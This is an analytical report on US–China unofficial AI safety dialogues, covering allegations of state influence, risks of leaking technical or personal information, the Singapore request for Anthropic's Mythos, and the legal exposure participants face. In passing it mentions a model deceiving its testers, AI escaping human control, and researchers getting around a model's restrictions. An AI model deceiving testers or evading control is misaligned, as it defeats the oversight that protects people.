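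Ten of the 17 companies that signed China's AI safety commitments in December 2024 contributed to these standards. The China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's protection of ethnic cultures. Alibaba's model named some but added official talking points. Zhipu regularly sends people to international safety meetings. They may well be sincere in their concern about bioweapons, but their company's "safe" model discusses Taiwan's democratisation only as separatism.

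Precise wording will make it harder for Beijing to present a joint statement as an endorsement of all this. The scientists' red lines name weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication, which nobody could easily stretch to cover a question about Uyghur music. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have worked on the same problem. At their thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 members used scenarios to compare what each side means by "loss of control", according to the university centre that runs the Chinese side (Tsinghua CISS, 2025).

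Beijing also wants recognition for the governance bodies it sponsors. The scientists' fourth dialogue ended in Shanghai on 25 July 2025, the day before China's main AI conference opened there. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang announced a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and a vice foreign minister invited other countries to help design it. Two signatories of the scientists' statement, Yoshua Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, gave keynote speeches, which probably added to the conference's prestige. Chinese companies' revised safety pledge, also released there, commits them to "actively participating in global dialogues" on AI safety.

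The timing may have been chosen for convenience, since so many of the participants were coming to Shanghai anyway. In AI Safety in China's summary, the scientists' requests do not include support for Li's organisation. Beijing had famous guests at its showcase, but there is no sign that it was able to edit their text.

If Beijing steers the dialogues, the most valuable thing it could gain would be relief from American export controls on AI chips. Chinese participants argue for this in public. In February 2025, according to a summary by the state broadcaster CGTN, Xue Lan, who later joined Senator Sanders's panel, found the chip restrictions counterproductive. An expert in Concordia AI's survey warned that "AI security" should not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI, cloud services or scientific exchange. The digital economy dialogue of October 2025 covered semiconductors, AI and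 mobile networks in one meeting, so a delegate could have tied progress on one to concessions on another.

Criticism of the US chip controls is weaker evidence of state steering than an attempt to bargain over them, because many Americans also think the controls are a mistake, some because they sell chips. A Chinese delegation that refused to discuss bioweapons until Washington relaxed the controls would plainly be steering the agenda. There is no public evidence of this happening in an AI safety dialogue, and neither the Beijing red lines nor the Venice proposals on verification includes a request for any relief from the controls.

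The US government has also steered some dialogues. The Pentagon paid for nuclear dialogues, and the Biden administration tested ideas in Track II meetings and asked retired officers to find out what their Chinese counterparts thought. If a Chinese ministry had given retired generals questions to ask in Washington, American critics would probably cite that as proof that Beijing runs the meetings.

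By the same standard, these are all cases of agenda steering, and most look sensible. But the American participants had more freedom to refuse and to criticise their government afterwards. Covert activity can't be compared fairly, because Joske's research covers only Chinese agencies.

### The allegations of 2026

In 2026 an argument about data centres turned into an accusation against people who discuss AI safety with China. Its main source is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026), published in May. The author, Sam Lyman, describes three "vectors" of influence:

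- Chinese and Russian state media, which have run stories blaming American data centres for high electricity prices.
- Non-profits funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman living in Shanghai, which oppose export controls and American AI companies.
- Foreign donors, chiefly a Swiss and a British billionaire, whose foundations support American campaign groups.

The institute has a stake in the debate, since it promotes Bitcoin and argues that American leadership in computing infrastructure is essential to national security. Lyman used to work for Riot Platforms, a company in digital assets and AI infrastructure, and then was chief speechwriter to Scott Bessent, who attacked the Sanders panel about three weeks before the report came out. The news site Domino Theory criticised the report for lacking rigorous independent investigation and cited Samm Sacks's view that Chinese state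 media are probably exploiting complaints that Americans already had.

Hardly any of the report bears on Track II. Lyman opens with the Sanders panel and calls it the "culmination" of an influence campaign, but his evidence about the two Chinese speakers is that state media often published or interviewed them, which one would expect of prominent Chinese professors with government posts. He also misdates Xue's CGTN interview, placing it less than three months before the panel when it aired fourteen months before. Lyman leaves open whether the three streams "formally coordinate", and the third has no obvious connection with Beijing's wishes.

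Politicians stated the claims more firmly as they repeated them. Lyman cites a charge sheet in which police in Delhi named the Chinese government as the "ultimate paymaster" of Singham's network. A charge sheet sets out police allegations before a court has ruled, but Lyman's conclusion refers to payments "judicially identified" as Chinese. *Cotton to DOJ* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026), a letter of 10 June asking the Justice Department to investigate, presents the allegation as something that "various investigations have found". Cotton also cited the Sanders panel and noted that Tsinghua hosts defence laboratories.

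Republican leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote to the FBI and the president's science advisers the same month. They cited evidence that "strongly suggests" foreign influence campaigns, according to Gizmodo. But E&E News' *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* reports that the studies behind the letter establish no direct coordination with foreign governments and rely on funding links, similar messages and shared ideology. In July six House members sent the Justice Department another letter, released by the Office of Representative Gooden (2026). They cited the institute and OpenAI and asked whether any group should have registered as a foreign agent, but did not mention Track II. A footnote cites a June Fox News story about a grand jury investigation into Singham's funding of left-wing groups. That investigation may yet produce better evidence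 about the funding.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) is more careful, but it also does not cover dialogues. OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first cluster's operators, probably staff of a private company with provincial government clients, posed as Americans worried about data centres and electricity bills. The second cluster produced cartoons and comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy, and OpenAI could not establish which institution was behind it. Most of the posts attracted little or no engagement. OpenAI has an interest in the matter, since it needs data centres and the second cluster had links to accounts spreading false claims about the company, but it reported the low engagement, which a company seeking only sympathy might have left out.

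Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, responded by blaming "United Front organisations and other entities", according to The Statesman's *How China-linked operators used ChatGPT to stir America's tech debates*. OpenAI had not mentioned the united front. Fake accounts run by a contractor look more like what Ohlberg calls external propaganda than united front work.

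Lyman was more measured before a House subcommittee in September. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026) reports his testimony that the social media platform X had disclosed a network of about 200,000 suspected fake Chinese accounts, of which about 200, or one in a thousand, posted against data centres. He also said that Americans' genuine concerns about data centres "need to be heard". A week later, Moolenaar and a colleague urged the tax authorities to examine China-linked funding of opposition to data centres, according to Nomani and Mizell's *China 'throwing gasoline on the fire' in AI data centers race* (2026).

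The testimony most relevant to Track II came from Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a think tank that studies China. Johnson said Beijing "cannot simply command" an American university or think tank, so it must cultivate relationships there. It can offer access to officials, data, funding and research partners, and can threaten people's visas. All of these could matter to a Western academic who hopes to attend next year's dialogue in Beijing. In IANS's account of the hearing, Johnson does not name an AI dialogue where this happened.

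### Has anyone caught an AI dialogue?

Nobody has publicly shown that any AI safety dialogue is a united front operation. No published document shows the United Front Work Department founding, funding or directing one, and no undercover officer is known to have taken part in one. But many Chinese participants almost certainly have ordinary state approval, and there is good evidence that both governments have steered agendas to some extent.

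The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring. China Reform Forum was cultivating foreigners in the early 2000s, and Joske's book did not appear until 2022. Confidential guest lists would make a similar operation in an AI dialogue harder to find. But critics who treat secrecy as evidence make their claim impossible to disprove. They could instead ask organisers who paid, who chose the Chinese delegation, and whether any sponsor answers to a united front or security body. An organiser who could not answer would deserve suspicion.

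### Why invite people the state approves?

Defenders of the dialogues have a good reply to the charge of state control, which is that a participant whom the state trusts can carry a warning to people in power. A dissident might give foreigners a more honest account of China but have no way to reach a minister. Participants tend to gain influence by staying close to government and lose independence in the process, a tradeoff that people who study Track II call the autonomy dilemma.

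Hinton's visit to Shanghai shows the kind of access official approval can bring. Around the time of the scientists' dialogue, he met Chen Jining, the city's Party secretary and one of the 24 Politburo members, and then a vice minister of science. He told the ministry that AI must remain under human control. According to AI Safety in China, he probably discussed the risk of losing control of AI, although the official summaries do not specify which dangers were discussed. Establishment scientists can also be blunter than critics expect. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned the Shanghai conference that AI in charge of its own training might escape human control.

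State approval doesn't stop scholars from discussing AI risks before their government is ready to, either. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua told China Daily, a state newspaper, that academics and think tanks "should go ahead" even where the government was not ready to discuss those risks directly. Officials may have been happy for her to say so, but an American who wants them to hear about the risks has no reason to object.

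The reply is weaker when the foreigners are the ones trying to learn something. A Chinese delegate may accurately report an American's warning to superiors and still give the American a false picture of Beijing's plans. Ku suggests keeping Chinese contacts but applying an "MSS discount" to what most of them say. The discount should be large for assurances about what China's leaders intend, and much smaller for a test result that an American laboratory can repeat.

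Access to Chinese leaders does not excuse covert intelligence work. China Reform Forum's officers could arrange meetings with those leaders, which was a large part of their appeal. A message given to Ding Huisong would certainly have reached the state, but so would anything else a visitor revealed, including which colleagues were short of money.

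## Whether the dialogues leak secrets

Participants can give secrets away even if everyone is who they claim to be. In May 2026, after the Trump administration said it would open AI talks with Beijing, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Semafor that such a channel would probably "involve intellectual property theft". He was talking about official negotiators. Professors and company engineers at unofficial meetings may not have security staff to brief them, as those negotiators do.

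### What participants could give away

One kind of secret that could leak is know-how, meaning anything that helps a rival build a stronger system. For example, a Chinese engineer might complain at dinner that a big training run keeps collapsing, and an American might reply that hers did too until her team changed the order of the data. The American may not think of this as a secret, but it could save a competitor months of failed experiments. Guest and colleagues add that laboratories that fear such leaks may keep their staff from attending. They also argue that faster progress leaves less time to prepare for dangerous systems, and that each additional developer who can build one adds another chance of carelessness.

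Dialogues can also lead to capability disclosure, where a rival learns how strong a system is but not how to build it. Participants might disclose this on purpose to win trust, or by accident while discussing where their company spends its research money. Guest and Williams point out that if an American keeps returning to AI-designed pathogens, her Chinese counterparts may also conclude, rightly or wrongly, that American models have become better at designing them. Knowing a system's capabilities can help a rival plan around its strengths or attack its weaknesses.

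Disclosing capabilities is not always harmful, and governments sometimes do it deliberately to reassure or deter. How disclosure affects the AI race is unclear. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which more disclosure makes a race more dangerous, and a later one in which this happens only if a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Secrecy can also add risk, because developers who overestimate a rival may cut corners to beat it. The national security objection to leaks is therefore stronger than the safety objection.

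The third loss is personal information about the participants. Over several days of meals and walks, a host can learn who is short of money, who resents an employer and who thinks science should have no borders. An approach might come months later, as an invitation to give a paid lecture or write a short report. Guest and Williams leave this danger out of their study. No choice of topics would remove it, because a guest who discusses only published papers all day could still mention at dinner that he is looking for a job.

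### Easier ways to get the same things

How much a meeting adds to these dangers depends on what a rival could get without it. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) described several other methods to a House committee. Mahmood works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump's AI agenda, and has a negative view of Chinese companies. Mahmood cites Anthropic, which counted more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic believes that Chinese developers used the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. A two-day seminar probably covers fewer than 500 questions, so it would take more than 32,000 seminars to ask as many.

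Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Beijing disputes such charges. In the summer of 2026, after American officials accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distillation, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

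In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking more than two thousand pages about Google's AI technology. Hackers have sent deceptive emails to OpenAI's staff. Companies can also get know-how legally, by hiring a rival's researchers, reading their papers or downloading models whose developers publish the weights. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and Chinese scientists already write more AI papers together than researchers from any other two countries. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the main source of foreign co-authors for American work on AI safety.

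A safety dialogue is a slower and less reliable way to collect know-how than other methods, but those methods have gaps. Distillation works only on a model that the attacker can query, and published papers tend to leave out failed experiments and unreleased systems. If a company restricts access to a model, the people who have used it are among the few sources left. Dialogues could also make other methods more effective. For example, someone who has spent three days with an engineer can better judge which phishing email she would open.

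Neither Mahmood nor Guest and Williams trace a theft or a recruitment to an AI safety dialogue. Mahmood's list of methods does not include such dialogues, and Guest and Williams, who set out to find how Track II meetings might leak, describe possibilities without citing a case. The nearest precedent, the spy-run China Reform Forum, did not deal with AI. This record is only mildly reassuring, because prosecutions can be slow and a careful recruit might never be prosecuted. Ding took his documents in 2022 and 2023, and the verdict came in 2026.

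### The request in Singapore

The best-known security scare about an AI dialogue came from a closed-door meeting in Singapore in April 2026. The Carnegie Endowment hosted it as a Track II dialogue, and Anthropic sent staff. That month Anthropic had revealed Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic limited access to a short list of companies and government agencies. A representative of a Chinese think tank asked the Anthropic staff for access to the model, and the company refused.

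The New York Times reported this in May, in the week that Trump met Xi in Beijing. Keegan's *China seeking access to Anthropic’s Mythos model* relays the Times's account that the request alarmed the White House and that Washington saw it as a possible attempt to get the model for the Chinese government. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* places the alarm at the National Security Council and adds that American officials told the Times Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Telecomlive also writes that the representative "cornered" the Anthropic staff, whereas Keegan writes only that the representative approached them.

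No secrets leaked, because the request was refused, and it had little chance of success. Anthropic had tightened its restrictions on Chinese users in September 2025, and Chhabra (2025), representing the company before a Senate committee, described its policy as stricter than any other frontier developer's. Anyone could also have made the request by email, without a dialogue.

The officials may be right about Beijing's approval, but neither summary gives their reasons. Routine permission to attend is different from an instruction to ask for a particular model. If Beijing did give that instruction, it was using an unofficial meeting to test an idea it could later disown, as the Biden administration did with its proposals for restarting military talks.

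The purpose of the request is also uncertain, because the same model can help a bank repair its software or help an attacker break in. The US Treasury had itself rushed to get access to Mythos to strengthen American defences, and Chinese banks presumably had flaws to fix too. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in August that officials in Beijing feared the model as an offensive weapon and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Someone with that fear would want Mythos for defence, but China's hackers would want it too, and Anthropic could not have given it to one group while keeping it from the other.

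The Chinese learned from the exchange that Anthropic would refuse a request for Mythos even in a friendly setting, and the Americans learned that somebody in China wanted it enough to risk an embarrassing refusal. This suggests that the Chinese had nothing as good. If so, the request revealed a little about their capabilities. It is only a hint, because people also ask for things to see how the other side will react.

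The clearest leak was of a closed-door conversation, which reached the National Security Council and then a newspaper within about a month. Participants who remember this will be more guarded, including Chinese scientists who might otherwise have admitted to a problem at home.

Two months after the meeting, the administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a newer version of Mythos for all foreign nationals, including some of its own employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. Keegan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the order followed a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had found ways around some of Fable's restrictions. That suggests the Singapore request was not the cause. Critics can fairly use the request to argue that companies should prepare their staff for awkward questions, but it doesn't show that asking them works.

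### Which topics are safer

Guest and Williams wrote a guide to this problem in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They consider a topic low-risk if people can discuss it usefully without revealing unpublished technical details or what unreleased systems can do. The table gives examples from their guide.

| Subject | Lower-risk discussion | More doubtful discussion |
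|---|---|---|
| Company practice | Lessons from bringing in outside auditors | Exactly how the auditors probe a model, which might expose its design or training data |
| Regulation | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Which dangers are most urgent, if the answer draws on unreleased models |
| Keeping AI from terrorists | When researchers should hold back a paper | How a company protects its model weights |
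| Safety methods | Detecting when a system behaves abnormally | Better ways to train a model on human feedback |
| Testing | Whether a model could escape its operators' control | Whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon |

One of the dialogues' safer subjects is how to prevent accidents when many AI systems interact. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped make American share prices plunge within minutes. Rival countries' AI systems will also interact in markets and on networks, where neither country can prevent such accidents alone. Research on preventing them makes these interactions safer but does little to make either country's systems more powerful.

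Tests for biological weapons risk are less clearly safe to discuss. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, testers have to draw out its most dangerous answers with careful prompts or extra training. Explaining how they did this partly explains how to misuse the model. Guest and Williams are less worried about tests of whether a model could escape control, because a government gains little from owning an AI that disobeys it. But they admit that work on testing whether a model can copy itself may also help people build better AI agents. This exception matters more in 2026 than when they wrote, because companies now sell agents that work alone for hours.

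An organiser can't judge the risk of a leak by subject alone, because it also depends on what the speaker knows. A philosopher who has never seen an unreleased model can discuss bioweapons without disclosing a company's secrets. An engineer from a leading laboratory might reveal something just by mentioning that her employer has tightened security, since listeners will wonder what it now has to protect. Guest and Williams also leave open how much leakage would be worth accepting in return for fewer accidents, so their brief can help an organiser identify risky topics but not decide which risks to take.

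### Safety methods that also improve the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of a safety method that also makes AI systems more useful. People compare pairs of a model's answers, and software learns to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the model to give answers that score well. This can teach a model to refuse a request for poison, but it also teaches the model to do what its user wants, which is valuable to any customer, including an army.

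According to Bucknall and colleagues, sharing such methods with a rival could backfire by pushing the whole field towards more dangerous systems or by helping the rival catch up. Explaining the basic feedback method at a meeting would now do neither, because researchers published it in 2017, but sharing an unpublished improvement could do both. Scientists can't always tell in advance whether sharing their work carries these risks. Guest and Williams note that research meant to make AI systems easier to understand seems to have helped developers build models that handle longer texts.

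Matt Sheehan of Carnegie warns in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a podcast transcript from May 2026, that learning to test for an ability may also indirectly help someone build it. He would still share fairly general information about testing, because Chinese laboratories test for extreme risks far less thoroughly than American ones do. This seems right for general advice, such as how to organise a team of testers, but it's a weak argument for sharing the specific prompts that worked in tests.

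Governments have made this kind of trade before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Sharing the designs made the United States safer. AI researchers would need to find safety methods that can be separated as cleanly from the systems they protect, which is plainly not true of human feedback.

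### Verification and the secrets it needs

Talks about verification run into secrecy sooner, because each government would be asking the other for facts that its own intelligence agencies want, whether inspectors were counting chips or testing a model.

*Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by a participant in Track II meetings, reports that some Chinese experts fear joint evaluations could be used to collect intelligence on Chinese AI companies. The evaluations might also expose sensitive industrial or government data. Beijing would probably refuse any inspection of a model's weights, code or training data. It might accept tests in which evaluators only put questions to the model, but both sides would find it hard to verify promises based on such tests.

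Bucknall and colleagues nevertheless rate verification research as one of the best subjects for rivals to work on together. Some of them help run the scientists' dialogues and so have an interest in that conclusion, but their argument is sound for the early stages of research. Researchers can design a way to check a training log and try it on a small public model without either country revealing where its chips are. Applying the method to a real system is harder because it requires access to that system. American and Soviet scientists could test nuclear verification together in 1988 only because both governments let them onto their test sites. No Track II participant can offer that kind of access to a data centre.

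### What Americans learn in return

Information also reaches Washington. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reported in July that former senior American officials thought talking to Beijing about AI would serve national security even if the talks produced nothing else. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said dialogue gives Americans "visibility into where China is going". She asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

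Chu was talking about contact with Chinese officials, so her argument applies only loosely to a meeting of professors. Her remarks also confirm what the Chinese experts fear, and they give any security official in Beijing who reads them a good reason to send delegates who know very little.

The information Americans can get this way is mostly political. They don't need a dialogue to measure a Chinese model whose weights are public, because they can download it. According to Geopolitechs, a US government centre did this with DeepSeek's V4 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. But benchmarks don't measure how worried Chinese officials are. In September 2025, Sheehan asked people involved in China's revised AI safety framework about extreme risks. They said the subject was on the agenda but they had not decided what they thought. After Mythos appeared, some of his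 contacts said officials treated it as one more cybersecurity problem, while others said officials seemed shaken and wanted to talk.

ChinaTalk's transcript doesn't show whether Sheehan heard any of this at a formal dialogue, but dialogues are a good place to have such conversations. Leading American companies have kept their strongest models closed, so Chinese participants have more to learn about what those models can do, while Americans have more to learn about what Beijing intends. A better idea of which Chinese officials take the risks seriously is useful to an American participant, as long as she didn't give away details of an unreleased model to get it. However, a false impression of China's caution could do more harm than a small technical leak.

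### Precautions and their price

Guest and colleagues advise organisers to keep to conceptual questions, discourage technical specifics, and invite people who will respect those limits. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, suggests that the US government should work with the leading developers before official talks, because they know which details are sensitive. He would exclude some subjects from the talks, such as specialised biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous and the prompts that testers use to make a model disclose sensitive data. The organisers of an unofficial dialogue could similarly ask a company's security staff to read the agenda beforehand.

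None of this protects people from being approached later. To guard against that, participants could travel with a laptop that holds no work files, and tell their employer about any offer of money or consultancy that follows the meeting. Guest and Williams suggest a debriefing afterwards, mainly so that participants can check whether they now overestimate the other side's AI. Employers could also use the debriefing to ask who showed unusual interest in whom.

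The Chatham House rule offers limited protection against leaks because participants can still repeat what they heard to their own governments. If an engineer lets slip an unpublished training method, she stays anonymous, but her employer's method is no longer secret. Organisers who want to protect such information need a separate rule against sharing it at the meeting.

Guest and Williams accept that such a rule often makes discussions less productive, because participants can't describe what they have seen in unreleased models. Excluding company staff would remove most of the secrets, but also the people who know most about the technology. The subjects that experts most want to discuss can also be among the most sensitive. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven former American officials and six people from Track II and AI safety to rate topics for official talks. The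 topics rated highest on both feasibility and value included how AI might contribute to chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Participants can discuss those threats using published research, but the most useful details are about how well the newest models perform and how testers found this out.

If a company has just caught its unreleased model deceiving testers, that finding is about the most valuable thing anyone could bring to a safety dialogue, but the company has good reason to keep it secret. The company could stay within the limits that Guest and Williams recommend by publishing a careful account before sending someone to discuss it. The Chinese scientists would then learn of the problem when everyone else did, perhaps months after the company found it.

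## What legal risks participants run

Publishing a finding before discussing it would help protect an employee legally, because American export rules don't cover published research. They can cover an unpublished slide that an engineer shows a Chinese scientist over lunch. Other laws also apply to unofficial dialogues, though they were aimed mainly at spies, lobbyists and arms dealers. No one is publicly known to have faced charges for taking part in an AI safety dialogue, but the rules are vague enough that a cautious employer might not let its staff attend.

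### The Logan Act

In 1798 George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, sailed to France to try to end an undeclared naval war. President Adams was furious, and Congress responded with the Logan Act. The act makes it a crime for an American citizen, anywhere in the world, to communicate with a foreign government without US authority in order to influence that government in a dispute with the United States or to defeat American policy. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

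Prosecutors have never won a conviction under the Logan Act. The US Department of Justice's *The Logan Act* (2020), an opinion written for the attorney general, found only two indictments. In 1803 a grand jury charged a Kentucky farmer over a newspaper article that favoured an alliance with France. In 1852 a grand jury charged a businessman, Jonas Levy, over a letter urging Mexico's president to reject a treaty, but the prosecution ended when the president would not hand over the letter. The opinion nevertheless concludes that the Act is constitutional and still enforceable.

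The department also reads the Act narrowly. Public advocacy doesn't count, because the speaker is not corresponding with anybody, and it thinks the Kentucky farmer broke no law. A joint statement on a website should therefore be safe. Presenting it in person to Chinese officials, as the scientists did in Beijing in 2024, is direct communication with a government, so the speaker's intent and authority matter.

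The dispute must also be one that the two governments are handling through diplomacy. In the early 1960s, government lawyers advised that private Americans could bargain with Cuba over prisoners from the Bay of Pigs invasion because the US government was not negotiating over them. Once governments are negotiating, an intent to interfere is enough, even if the citizen hopes to help. Now that official AI talks have resumed, an American who privately presses a Chinese official to accept a particular inspection clause comes closer to the conduct the Act describes than she would have in 2025.

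Permission from the executive branch removes this legal risk, and it can be informal. In 1961 a Justice Department lawyer thought talks with Cuba might be legally doubtful, except that the president had said he didn't object. The Americans who met Pentagon officials before flying to Thailand could make a similar argument, though a briefing is not quite permission.

In the closest precedent, from 1917, the State Department refused passports to Americans who wanted to attend a socialist peace conference in Stockholm and warned that going would violate the Logan Act. But it said it would not use the Act against people at unofficial conferences that discussed peace "in the abstract". It objected to Stockholm because some delegates had at least semi-official status from hostile governments. Someone who wanted to stop an AI safety dialogue today could make much the same objection to its Chinese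 participants.

Politicians mostly use the Logan Act to attack each other. Senator Barry Goldwater accused Richard Nixon of breaking it in 1976, when the former president visited China as a private citizen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Conducting Foreign Relations Without Authority* (2015), the State Department said it knew of no basis for believing that Nixon had the intent the Act prohibits.

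### Laws on foreign agents

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) is a more practical worry because prosecutors use it. They have brought several dozen criminal charges since 2016, according to the law firm Covington's guide, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026). The Act requires people to register with the Justice Department if they do certain work in the United States at the "order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal. That work includes trying to influence American policy or public opinion and representing the principal's interests to officials.

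Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, a foreign principal can be any foreign person or organisation, so a Chinese university qualifies. The Act requires neither a contract nor a payment, and sets no minimum amount of activity. If a Tsinghua professor asks an American friend to arrange a meeting at the State Department, the friend may have to register for doing so.

Universities and think tanks often rely on an academic exemption. The US Code's *Exemptions* excuses people who engage "only" in genuine religious, scholastic, academic or scientific pursuits, or the fine arts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exemptions under sections 3(d) and (e) of the Act* denies the exemption to anyone who also engages in political activities for the foreign principal. Seminars on how to test a model fit the exemption well, but a participant who then lobbies a senator at the host's request falls outside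 it. Many dialogues are held partly so that participants will talk to officials afterwards.

However, people need an exemption only if they are acting for a foreign principal. An American who comes home and tells officials what she thinks is speaking for herself. In 1989 the Justice Department told Congress that Henry Kissinger did not have to register for advising foreign clients, because a "political consultant" had to do more than advise, for example by arranging meetings with American officials. By that standard, most participants face little legal risk as long as they don't carry out tasks for their hosts.

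Official policy on FARA enforcement is mixed. In early 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors" and told the department's FARA unit to concentrate on civil enforcement and guidance. That September the president directed agencies in a memorandum to use FARA against groups with foreign ties that take part in what the administration considers political violence or intimidation. Members of Congress have since asked for foreign-agent investigations of AI campaign groups. Few court decisions clarify FARA's wording, as Covington points out, though the firm sells advice on FARA and so has a reason to emphasize its risks.

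The US Code's *Agents of foreign governments* sets out a separate offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison. It covers anyone who agrees to operate in the United States under a foreign government's direction or control without notifying the attorney general. It has no academic exemption, and the work need not be political. A visitor to Beijing who agreed to return to the United States and report on colleagues for a Chinese ministry would be at risk, but one who only listened to the ministry's officials would not.

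Britain, where the scientists met in April 2026, has had a similar register since July 2025. People must register if a foreign power directs them to influence British politics, and those who don't can face up to two years in prison. A stricter tier covers a wider range of activities for named states, which included Russia and Iran but not China when the scheme began.

### Export controls and the closed door

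Export law is the most likely to affect an honest participant, because it can apply to a technical conversation. Under *Release*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, a person can release technology by letting a foreigner inspect an item, or by talking or writing to a foreigner "in the United States or abroad". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. US permanent residents are exempt. A similar rule applies when an American in Singapore shows controlled technology to a Chinese national.

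"Technology" here means information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A warning that AI might help terrorists would not qualify, but instructions for reproducing an unpublished training method probably would. A lot of technology can still go to China without a licence, depending on what it is and who receives it.

The export rules exclude anything already available to the public without restriction. Under *Published*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, this includes material distributed without limit at a conference "generally accessible to the interested public". In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security told a business that a seminar could qualify as open if the fee was reasonably related to its costs and the organisers intended all interested and technically qualified people to be able to attend. An organiser who picks 20 guests and keeps their names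 secret can't meet that test. Holding a closed meeting helps participants speak candidly, but it also removes one of the best legal protections for what they say.

A second exclusion covers fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as scientific work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and on which they have accepted no commercial or security restrictions. The exclusion covers results even before publication if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. It no longer applies once a company decides to keep a result proprietary. A company engineer might therefore need a licence to describe an experiment to someone, even if a university scientist could describe a nearly identical one to the same person without a licence.

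Joint research also has some protection. The 2018 edition of the *Code of Federal Regulations* treats a manuscript as published when its author sends it to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers intending to publish it. Participants who want to work on a verification method together are better protected if they start by planning a paper.

### What the Entity List forbids

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence has been on the Entity List since 25 March 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the notice in the Federal Register three days later, and the law required no warning or public comment. The eleven others named in the notice are a related company and makers of servers and supercomputers. None is a university or think tank. Zhipu and several related companies were added to the list in January 2025, according to the Federal Register.

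Americans need a licence to send the academy anything covered by the export rules, including ordinary items that other Chinese buyers can get without one. Officials refuse these licences by default. Whether an American needs a licence to share an unpublished slide with an unlisted Chinese university depends mainly on how sensitive its contents are, whereas sharing it with the academy requires one if the export rules apply to the slide at all.

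A listing does not bar Americans from meeting the academy's staff, listening to them, reading their papers or signing a statement with them. Americans can also give the staff published research, which the rules do not cover, but they have to be careful about what else they tell them. The listing does not freeze the academy's money or stop it from paying for a conference room.

It is harder to get off the US Entity List than to be put on it. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury adds names by majority vote but can remove them only unanimously, so a single department can block a removal. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025) reports that the academy protested that its research is public and that it has taken part in international dialogues on AI safety. This may show good intentions, but it doesn't answer the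 accusation that the academy built AI models for defence purposes. *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* (ABC News) quotes the academy describing itself as "a private non-profit scientific research institution", although it runs on government money.

### Sanctions

Sanctions that freeze assets are much harsher than the Entity List. If the US Treasury has blocked an organisation, Americans can do almost no business with it, and accepting a hotel room from it or providing it with a service could be a violation. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison, as they do under export law.

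The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for most American sanctions, bars the president from restricting trade in "information or informational materials" such as books, films and articles. The Treasury applies this exemption to finished works, but not to work made to order or to consulting. An American could send a sanctioned scientist a published paper on AI risk, but would need legal advice before writing a custom report for the scientist's institute. Organisers therefore have to check both guests and sponsors against the Treasury's list as well as Commerce's.

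### Eighteen days in June

Export control rules can change quickly. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also shut out foreign partners who were using the models to defend computer networks. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos only days earlier, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

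On 26 June Anthropic said the government would let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5. Commerce lifted the directive on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide the next day.

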